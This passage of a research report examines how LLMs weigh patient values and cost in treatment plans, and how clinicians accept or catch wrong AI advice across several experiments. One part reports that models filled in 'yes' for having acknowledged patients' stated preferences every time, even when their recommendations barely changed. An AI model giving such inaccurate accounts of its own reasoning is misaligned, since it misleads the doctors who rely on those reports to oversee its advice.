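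Each model also rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5. When the patient's preference was not stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A doctor who did not know the patient's wishes would therefore have started with a more or less aggressive recommendation depending on which product the hospital had bought.

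The answer form had a yes-or-no field for whether the model had acknowledged the patient's values. All four models filled in "yes" every time the patient had stated a preference. Their ratings moved much less:

| | Average shift, as a share of the 4-point range | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 75% |
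| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.13 | 63% |

These shifts range from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Statements about risk and about quality of life moved the ratings most, and statements about autonomy moved them least. DeepSeek-R1, whose ratings shifted most, was also the only model that sometimes answered "no" when asked on the form whether the patient's values had influenced its recommendation.

These numbers support only tentative conclusions. With two cases and one answer per version, a single odd response could noticeably change a model's average. Nobody checked the self-ratings against a clinician's opinion, so a model might change its plan substantially and still rate it a 3, or change the rating and leave the plan alone. The index also understates how much some models respond to patients' values. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, a quarter of the range, however strongly the patient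 wants less treatment. A patient who says she wants to make her own decisions hasn't asked for a more or less aggressive plan, so a small shift may be the right response.

The study is still good evidence that a doctor shouldn't rely on a model's statement that it considered the patient's wishes. That statement appeared every time, whether the rating had moved a lot, a little or in the wrong direction.

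ValuePrism offers some support from a larger set of cases. When the researchers reworded the phrases describing what was at stake, three models departed from their usual answers in fewer than 9% of trials. When they reversed the meaning of those phrases, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%. The models were responding to the content, but most of their answers stayed the same. Some of those answers probably should have stayed the same, because a patient's changed wish may not outweigh everything else in the case.

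Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better, using only the heart case. Asking it either to score each treatment against several criteria or to state its own default leanings first raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 63%. This is a difference of one statement out of eight and could easily be chance. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case slightly reduced the average shift.

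A reviewer can run a simple version of this experiment. She asks for a plan with the patient's preference included, then asks again in a new conversation with the opposite preference. If both plans recommend the anticoagulant at the same dose, the preference made no difference. That may be correct, because at a stroke risk of 10% the drug was the better choice for every woman in the earlier example, however she felt about strokes and bleeds. At 4%, the better choice depended on the woman's preference, so if the two plans were identical, the reviewer would have to weigh that preference herself.

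### A lean towards more care

The amount of care a model orders is the default that researchers have measured most concretely. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a plan, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals at Medicare rates. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans.

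In Healthtech Analytics' *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), plans from the cheapest of the 20 general-purpose models averaged $209 per visit, about twice the cost of the physicians' plans, and those from the most expensive averaged $599. Tests accounted for $176 of the AI plans and $71 of the physicians', a gap that made up a little under half of the total cost difference. Most of the extra testing came from visits where the physician had ordered no tests, about two-thirds of all visits. Depending on the model, the AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a routine set of blood count, metabolic panel, thyroid function and cholesterol. Systems built for medicine recommended no less care than general chatbots.

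A habit of ordering tests implies a judgement about values, even if nobody intended one. The threshold formula justifies testing everyone with a 2% chance of a disease only if finding a case does at least 49 times as much good as a needless test does harm. That might be reasonable for a cheap blood test. But a slightly abnormal result can lead to a scan, a biopsy and weeks of worry, and a patient who dreads hospitals would consider that harm much greater.

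The study doesn't prove that the models' recommendations give more weight to caution than physicians do, because the physicians had seen the patients and the models had only the notes. A doctor who has watched a patient walk and talk can reasonably skip a test that she would order if she had only a written description. Some of the extra tests may have been meant to make up for that missing information. Telling the models to be careful with money narrowed the gap but didn't close it, which suggests that the default partly reflected priorities that an instruction could change and partly something else.

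A higher cost does not mean that the care was wasted. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines supported and the physician had left out, and a reviewer who deleted every extra test to save money would lose those additions. The $314 is also the price of a plan that nobody carried out, and how much of that plan would reach the patient depends on the person who signs the orders.

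By contrast, Israeli researchers found that six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases (Blizovsky, *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests*, 2026, in Hebrew). The models' mistakes were concentrated where doctors also disagree, a pattern Swan describes too in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (2026). The low rate may be compatible with the previous study's result, because a model could correctly reject a test that experts have identified as useless and still add a standard blood panel, which no guideline forbids, when asked for a whole plan.

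Whether a model should lean the other way is a political question as well as a medical one. Owens and Bettelheim quote Bob Wachter, who heads the medicine department at UC San Francisco and warns that a machine set to do the best for each individual would push the health system toward bankruptcy, but that if cost-effectiveness were the default, people would soon be talking about "AI death panels". He proposes that tools show doctors several options and the trade-offs of each. This would help the doctor treating the woman with atrial fibrillation by listing "no anticoagulant" beside the drug, with the strokes and bleeds expected under each. Someone would still have to decide which options to list and which to put first.

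### Labels for a model's values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper in *NEJM AI*, proposes that clinical AI tools carry a "Values In the Model" label, like the nutrition label on food. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The label would cover allocative values, which concern money and shared resources, and individual-care values, which concern the patient, such as how a tool weighs length of life against its quality. As an example of allocative values, a tool shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each scan might suggest an MRI for a 60-year-old man with back pain, while one tuned by an insurer might suggest physiotherapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either plan, so the man's doctor would want to know who had shaped the advice.

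Developers would have to disclose some of the information on the label, such as whether they had tuned a tool to favour an insurer's interests. The rest would come from testing each tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases, and the label could then show, for example, that a tool's answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

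*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect those human answers. The motivation is triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, for which hospitals already use AI. A large part of the effort would be a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, which would record both what professionals and the public decide and what they think the decision ought to be. It is important to keep the two separate because, if most doctors in a region order a scan for back pain out of fear of lawsuits, a record of their decisions would make ordering the scan look like the standard a model should meet.

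It also matters whose answers the project collects. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that an audience member at a conference asked Kohane whether the values in medical AI should reflect different countries' laws, social norms and economic circumstances. A single world average would suit few places. National averages would fit better, but they still can't show what an individual patient wants.

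The research so far suggests that a useful label would need to name the model version, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 differed on 6 of 50 cases. It would probably also need separate entries for each field of medicine. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice at 4 for Basu's heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, though one case in each field is far too few to establish a pattern. The label should avoid exact percentages, because a model's share for autonomy depends on how physicians score the options, and they often disagree. The evidence can support "further from the physicians than most other models", but not "autonomy: 6%". The test cases would also need regular replacement, because developers may end up training new models on the old cases.

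Suppose a hospital had such a label, showing that the tool tends to order more tests than physicians do and gives little weight to patients' refusals. A reviewer could use it to decide where to spend her time. For each suggested test, she might ask what she would do differently if the result were abnormal, and she might check the notes for anything the patient has refused before. If a decision could go either way, she could consult a second tool labeled as having different tendencies. Chandak and colleagues raise the idea of using several models together, but caution that choosing the models and their weights is itself a decision about values.

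The label would be a poor reason to reject a particular recommendation. It describes the tool's general tendency to favour treatment, but contains no information about this woman's stroke risk or how she feels about bleeding. Even if the tool recommends too many anticoagulants overall, its recommendation may be right for her.

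## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

A doctor who knows that a tool leans towards treatment still has to judge each recommendation. To measure how well clinicians do this, researchers deliberately give them wrong AI advice and count how often they follow it. This way the researchers know which advice was wrong, and they couldn't tell that from a hospital's log of overrides.

### Treatment decisions

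In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. The physicians read that an AI had classified each patient as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, with 30 patients in each group. For each patient, a physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient recovered.

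Recovery did not depend on a patient's label. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

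| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians gave a useful drug to about 10 fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. At those recovery rates, about five patients who would otherwise have recovered stayed ill. In the second experiment, the physicians both believed the labels and thought a useless drug worked.

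Although the rating of 51 in the first experiment looks almost perfect, the physicians in the second gave nearly the same rating to a drug that did nothing. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. The physicians may have noticed how often patients recovered after taking the drug and paid little attention to how often they recovered without it.

The physicians' own choices also made the AI look right. In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered on average, compared with 14 of the others, because the physicians had treated more of them. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the classification worked. She could see that it didn't only by comparing the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. The same could happen in a real clinic if doctors withhold a drug from patients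 a model marks as poor candidates and then see those patients do badly.

The first experiment also measured the physicians' attitudes to AI in general and how reliable they thought this AI was. Neither had a clear effect on how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge to check the labels against, and medical training encourages doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and they probably assumed it had. The researchers answer that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries the physicians had just seen. This is convincing for the ratings in the second experiment, which were far from 0, but less so for the treatment choices, because a physician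 who trusts the label at the start has a sensible reason to act on it until enough results have come in.

An earlier study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), tested 220 clinicians on written cases of a real disease, major depression. Some cases came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the clinicians' choices by a statistically significant amount. Vinas and colleagues cite this study as one of several that suggest people don't correct an AI's mistakes enough.

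A choice counted as "accurate" here if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists, although the best antidepressant often depends on which side effects a patient minds most. A lorry driver may want to avoid drowsiness above all, while someone who can't sleep may welcome it.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) reported a more recent experiment in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. The advice was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly.

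They rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they had just learned repeatedly that the AI was unreliable. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rejection rates may be a little lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than their trust in right ones. Many of them seem to have doubted the advice and accepted it anyway, so a reviewer who feels uneasy about a plan has some reason to check it before signing.

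### Diagnosis, and what to compare it with

A wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong treatment plan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

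Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse through the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that often responds to treatment. The altered advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the case included no such test. A physician could have caught this error without knowing much neurology by looking for the test in the case.

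Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

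These averages probably understate how much an error affects a physician who reads it. Three of the six recommendations were sound even in the second group. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the planted errors.

But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so the gap combines two effects. Flawed advice may have led some physicians away from a diagnosis they would have reached on their own. Others would have got the case wrong on their own but right with correct advice. If the physicians would have averaged 80% without AI, correct advice added about 5 points and flawed advice took away about 7. If they would have averaged 73%, flawed advice neither helped nor harmed them on average. The trial had no group without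 AI, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities.

If clinicians decide as well with a wrong recommendation as they would with none, a tool that is sometimes wrong is no worse than having no tool. But if wrong recommendations lead them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, a hospital has to weigh the patients the tool helps against those it harms.

Two other studies did measure unaided performance, and both found that clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with none. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, they were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than without AI.

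Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden to decide whether each of 21 eardrum photographs showed an acute infection, fluid without an acute infection, or a normal ear. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for an acute infection, so a wrong answer can lead to a needless prescription. The participants then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probabilities from an invented AI that pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three of them.

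| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pictures where the AI was right | 67% | 83% |
| 3 pictures where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% |

Right advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount. Participants did better overall with the AI (75% correct, against 64% without it) because it was right six times as often as it was wrong. The average participant gained nearly three correct answers on the 18 pictures the AI got right and lost half of one on the three it got wrong. If the AI had been wrong half the time and participants had responded the same way, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

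The three pictures with wrong advice were also harder than the others, even without AI, so many participants would have got them wrong anyway. Counting only the final answers would therefore overstate the harm the AI did. The clearest evidence of harm is that participants first gave 322 right answers for those pictures, then changed 174 of them to wrong answers when the wrong advice appeared.

### Errors that nobody planted

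Hedman and colleagues chose which pictures the AI would get wrong. A real model may make mistakes on the same cases that doctors find misleading.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) covers 140 simulated consultations in which physicians saw an AI's suggestions as they talked to the patient. The AI's suggested diagnosis was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those (57%). That looks like a high rate of over-reliance.

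But the researchers also ran the AI during another 120 consultations without showing the physicians its advice. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the physicians made the same mistake in 19, or 40%. They can't have copied the AI, so something about the case must have led to both errors, perhaps that a common illness explained most of the symptoms. Judging by these figures, most of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway. The remaining difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a large effect from seeing the advice.

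Given this result, a planted-error study that counts agreement with wrong advice but has no unaided group will overstate how much the AI is to blame. On the other hand, natural errors may be harder for a reviewer to catch than planted ones. Most doctors know enough to notice a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an easy case, but when the model is wrong because the case is misleading, the doctor is likely to find the wrong answer plausible too. A reviewer helps most when she makes different mistakes from the model, and a hospital can't assume that she does.

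### Is AI advice worse than other bad advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) respond to such findings by arguing that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A doctor who hears the wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague may also stop looking for the right one. If so, calling the effect a bias towards machines is misleading.

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. They received written advice that was right for six of the patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, which allowed a comparison of responses to the same advice under different labels.

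The radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were just as likely to be misled by it. A doctor who says she is sceptical of AI may therefore be no safer as a reviewer.

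*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed it came from. This supports the reply less directly than the X-ray experiment does, because equal adoption rates show that the label didn't matter, but not how well the doctors could tell sound advice from unsound.

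In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had given a similar task to anonymous internet users who weren't doctors, without presenting the classification as an AI's. Those participants also believed the false labels and failed to learn from the recoveries.

Zwaan and colleagues are probably right about the psychology, but AI advice may still carry a special risk because doctors receive it differently. As Gaube and colleagues observe, a doctor usually consults a colleague after assessing the patient herself, whereas software can present its answer first and lead her to search for evidence that fits. She also consults colleagues about only some of her patients, while software can comment on all of them. And a model that is wrong about apixaban could mislead thousands of doctors on the same day, far more than would ask a mistaken colleague.

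### Whether experience protects a reviewer

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they don't know the right answer, we would expect experts to follow it less often. Three studies of medical images compared clinicians with different levels of experience.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to Sánchez, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Hedman and colleagues grouped their doctors by years of practice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of brain arteries, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst) where there was none. The table gives the share of those readings in which the reader correctly called the scan unremarkable.

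| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: accuracy with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Eardrums: accuracy without AI, then with wrong advice | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |
| Brain scans: called unremarkable without AI, then with a false alarm | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |

The three groups of radiologists read mammograms almost equally well when the AI's advice was right, though the most experienced group did best in every comparison. The groups differed more when the advice was wrong, and a hospital would not have seen that difference while the AI was working well.

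How well experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice varies a lot, however. The most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the false alarms completely, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. But in their results for the three eardrum pictures with wrong advice, doctors with at least 11 years of practice lost 20 points, compared with 16 for those with five years or less. The experienced doctors did better mainly because they started from a higher level. That is still good for patients, but it suggests that they knew more about eardrums, not that they were more critical of the AI.

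None of the three studies is strong enough to settle the question. Each group in the brain-scan study made only 30 readings of scans with false alarms. The eardrum comparison depends on three pictures and 34 doctors in the most experienced group. The mammogram study has the same problem as Qazi and colleagues' trial: it compares wrong advice with right advice, so the difference between them includes the help readers missed when the advice was wrong. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like these as a reason for further research, not as proof.

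These studies also test experts on work they do every day. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' two experiments had practiced for an average of 13 years in one and 11 in the other, but that experience didn't help them much with a disease they had never seen. Experience may also be little help to the many clinicians who ask a chatbot about fields other than their own.

### Doctors who kept their own opinion

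Clinicians don't always over-rely on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with advice from an AI, and relied mostly on their own judgment.

The researchers used two measures to separate helpful reliance on the AI from harmful reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who never changed her answer would get no benefit from the AI, scoring 100% for self-reliance and 0% for AI reliance.

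The participants in the eardrum study scored 46% on the second measure, keeping 148 of the 322 answers that were right at first. Dermatologists may have done better because recognising lesions is central to their work, while an eardrum is one of many things a family doctor examines. But clinicians can also be wrong to keep their own diagnosis. A dermatologist who rejects the AI's correct diagnosis of melanoma makes a much worse mistake than one who needlessly biopsies a harmless mole.

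Gaube and colleagues looked at whether particular individuals are easy to mislead. Two of their cases came with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. They call those who got both wrong "susceptible", but none of the characteristics they measured predicted who would be.

Much of this variation may have been luck, since each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, about 25% would miss both and 25% would catch both, which is very close to what happened. The results for the other physicians also fit if each of them had about a 38% chance of catching each error. Some doctors may well be better at catching errors than others, but a hospital would need to test them on many more than two cases to find out which.

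### When errors are rarer

Wrong advice was common in most of these experiments. It made up 14% of the advice in the eardrum study, 25% in the X-ray study, 30% in the mammogram study and 52% in Choudhury and colleagues' study. Researchers include so many errors because, if the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, each busy doctor would have to work through hundreds of cases before the study had enough errors to analyse.

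The error rate affects whether the same reviewer does good or harm. Choudhury and colleagues' participants caught 50% of wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of right ones. Suppose they reviewed 1,000 recommendations at each of two error rates and behaved in the same way:

| | 52% of advice is wrong | 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 262 | 25 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 262 | 25 |
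| Right recommendations rejected | 78 | 156 |

When the AI is less accurate, the reviewers catch more than three errors for every good recommendation they reject, but when it is more accurate, they reject about six good recommendations for every error they catch. If rejecting good advice always led to worse treatment and catching an error always led to the right treatment, the review would help patients overall only when more than about 25% of the advice was wrong. Some errors are more serious than others, so a review that caught a few fatal mistakes could be worthwhile even if it caused many small delays.

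Real reviewers probably wouldn't behave the same way at both error rates. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row is likely to reject fewer good ones, but she may also read less carefully and miss an error she would have caught on her first day. These experiments don't show which change would be larger. Most lasted no more than an hour or two, and complacency may take months to develop.

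Other differences between a written case (a vignette) and a clinic could make AI errors either more or less likely to be caught in practice. Doctors may take more care with their own patients, since carelessness in an experiment harms nobody. They can also examine a real patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose that they missed. But unlike a doctor on a ward at night, a study participant usually has a quiet room and a single task, and may suspect that the advice contains errors.

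A vignette study is good evidence that wrong advice can change what clinicians decide, because the researchers control everything else. It can also show whether one group of clinicians resists wrong advice better than another, provided that both see the same cases. It can't measure what share of AI errors reach patients in a hospital. For example, Choudhury and colleagues' result does not mean that nurses accept half of the mistakes in real AI plans. Trials in clinics come closer to measuring that share. This report later covers those trials, as well as experiments that tested ways to make reviewers more careful, such as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

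### Errors about what the patient wants

None of these experiments measured whether the clinician's decision matched what the patient wanted. Vinas and colleagues deliberately left out all patient information except the AI's label. Jacobs and colleagues compared antidepressant choices with an expert consensus, and Choudhury and colleagues decided in advance which recommendations were correct.

A newer study that comes closer to a treatment decision uses the same standard. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents wrong AI estimates in breast imaging and asked them what to do next for each patient. The researchers compared each answer with a reference plan and counted it as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion instead. This is a sensible way to test whether residents copy a mistake, but it doesn't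 account for a woman who would rather have another scan in six months than a biopsy now.

The evidence in this section is about the first of the reviewer's jobs, catching errors of fact and reasoning. It doesn't show how well clinicians notice that a plan conflicts with a patient's wishes. They might be better at that, because "I don't want any more tablets" is easier to understand than an X-ray, or worse, because a plan with no medical error gives them no reason to pause.

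Researchers could test this with the same methods. They might write a case about the 84-year-old woman's neighbour, who wants to take as few pills as possible and whose stroke risk is at a level where her preference should decide the treatment. The notes would record her preference, and the AI would recommend apixaban at the correct dose. One group of doctors would see the recommendation and another would not. If fewer doctors in the first group discussed not prescribing the drug, the AI would have drawn their attention away from what she wanted. A harder version would leave her preference out of the notes and have an actor play the patient, who would mention it only if the doctor asked.

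## Does clinician review lead to better plans and better outcomes?

Experiments with deliberate errors show how clinicians respond to bad advice. In practice, clinicians usually receive much more good advice than bad, and a hospital needs to know whether patients end up with better plans overall. Comparing clinicians with and without AI advice shows whether the AI helps the clinician. To measure what clinician review adds, researchers have to compare the final plan with the one the AI would have given by itself, but studies often leave that comparison out.

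### Two hundred written cases

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google asked nine primary care physicians to plan the care of 200 invented patients, with one doctor per patient. For each patient, the doctor first wrote a plan without AI, then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google LLM, and could revise their own plan.

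Another LLM graded every plan from 1 to 4 against *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that summarises current recommendations for doctors. Only plans that scored 4 counted as adherent, though a reasonable alternative, such as a similar drug, could earn a 4. The share of adherent plans rose from 50.5% before the AI's advice to 70.0% after it. In response to the advice, doctors made changes that raised the grades of 51 plans and lowered the grades of six.

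| Type of case | Adherent before AI | Adherent after AI | Plans upgraded | Plans downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic (95) | 61% | 74% | 16 | 5 |
| Emergency or general hospital (52) | 52% | 73% | 13 | 0 |
| Specialist care (53) | 30% | 60% | 22 | 1 |

The doctors gained most on specialist cases, which they would rarely manage themselves. Five of the six downgrades came from ordinary clinic cases, where the doctors had less to learn from the AI.

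The AI did better by itself. The same grader rated 163 of its 200 plans (81.5%) as adherent, and the doctors, after seeing the reference answers, accepted 158 of the 200 (79%). Only 140 of the doctors' revised plans were adherent, so in at least 23 cases a doctor reviewed an adherent plan and ended up with a non-adherent one.

The doctors' revised plans scored lower than the AI's, but the measure favours the AI. An LLM can easily list every test and precaution, while a doctor usually writes down the next few steps and leaves the rest for another visit. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that their grading may reward exhaustive answers, and AI plans also tend to cost more, as described in an earlier section. They also tuned the grader on the AI's plans for these same 200 cases and didn't check it in the same way on doctors' plans. The doctors were revising their own plans rather than correcting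 the AI's, and a busy doctor may see no reason to add another blood test to a plan that already works.

How much the AI's advice helped the doctors is uncertain too. No group revised its plans without seeing the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors reconsidering their plans.

In one case, the doctor's final plan was better than both the doctor's first plan and the AI's. A 45-year-old woman had been tired, forgetful and sensitive to cold for four months, which suggested an underactive thyroid. Her doctor's first plan left out a hormone test. The AI recommended starting thyroid hormone before test results could confirm the diagnosis. The doctor added the test, rejected the early prescription and got the top grade. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

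### Earlier experiments

Goh and colleagues had already tested AI advice on treatment decisions in a randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in 2025. They gave 92 physicians five written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The GPT-4 group scored 43% on an expert-written marking scheme, and the other group scored 36%. The trial had a control group, so it is better evidence than the Google study that AI advice improves plans for written cases. The GPT-4 group also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain.

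GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. The estimated difference was too imprecise to show whether the physicians had slightly improved or slightly worsened its answers.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

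The Google result fits this pattern. Doctors scored 50.5%, the AI scored 81.5%, and the combination scored 70%. A reviewer who is right less often than the AI needs a decisive fact, like Meehl's broken leg, to justify changing its plan, as with statistical formulas.

Written cases include few such facts. The doctors in the Google study read the same description of the patient as the AI did, so they couldn't contribute a finding from the examination or a remark the patient made on the way out. The study is a fair test of whether doctors improve the AI's medical reasoning, but it leaves out much of what review is supposed to add.

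### What a guideline score can miss

A plan that scores high for adherence can also conflict with what a patient wants. Another part of the Google study used the case of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The US edition of the reference work recommends a statin for her, but the international edition, following British guidance, doesn't routinely recommend one until the risk reaches 10%.

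Suppose her American doctor explains that a statin might cut that risk by about a quarter, so roughly one in 90 women like her would benefit over ten years. She says she would rather not take a daily tablet for that, and the doctor leaves it out of the plan. The grader's instructions treat omitting a core first-line drug as a moderate deviation, so this plan would probably score 2 out of 4, although it would match the guidance in London. If the AI then persuaded the doctor to prescribe the statin anyway, the study would record an upgrade.

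Bergamaschi and colleagues accept that good care often departs from a guideline because of a patient's preferences or other illnesses. Some of the 23 or more cases in which the doctor didn't end up with a plan that followed the guideline may have been sensible departures for these reasons, but nobody can count them because the patients existed only on paper and couldn't answer questions.

The score is still useful for some decisions. In another of the 200 cases, the AI's advice led a doctor to put tuberculosis at the top of the list of possible diagnoses and to add a chest X-ray, sputum tests and isolation. Hardly any patient's values would justify missing tuberculosis, so adherence is a reasonable measure for decisions like that one, though a poor one for decisions about a preventive drug with a small benefit.

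### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The largest LLM study to follow real patients and measure whether they did better took place at clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The reviewers were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own but aren't physicians, so the results may not apply to hospital consultants.

The AI's role was also different. The officer wrote the notes and the plan, and a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, commented on them in the background. A green light meant it had found no problem, a yellow light offered optional advice, and a red alert warned of a serious concern in a pop-up. The officer then decided whether to change anything.

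NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how combining AI alerts with a clinician's examination could help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, which the AI couldn't have detected itself, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert, she would have sent the boy home.

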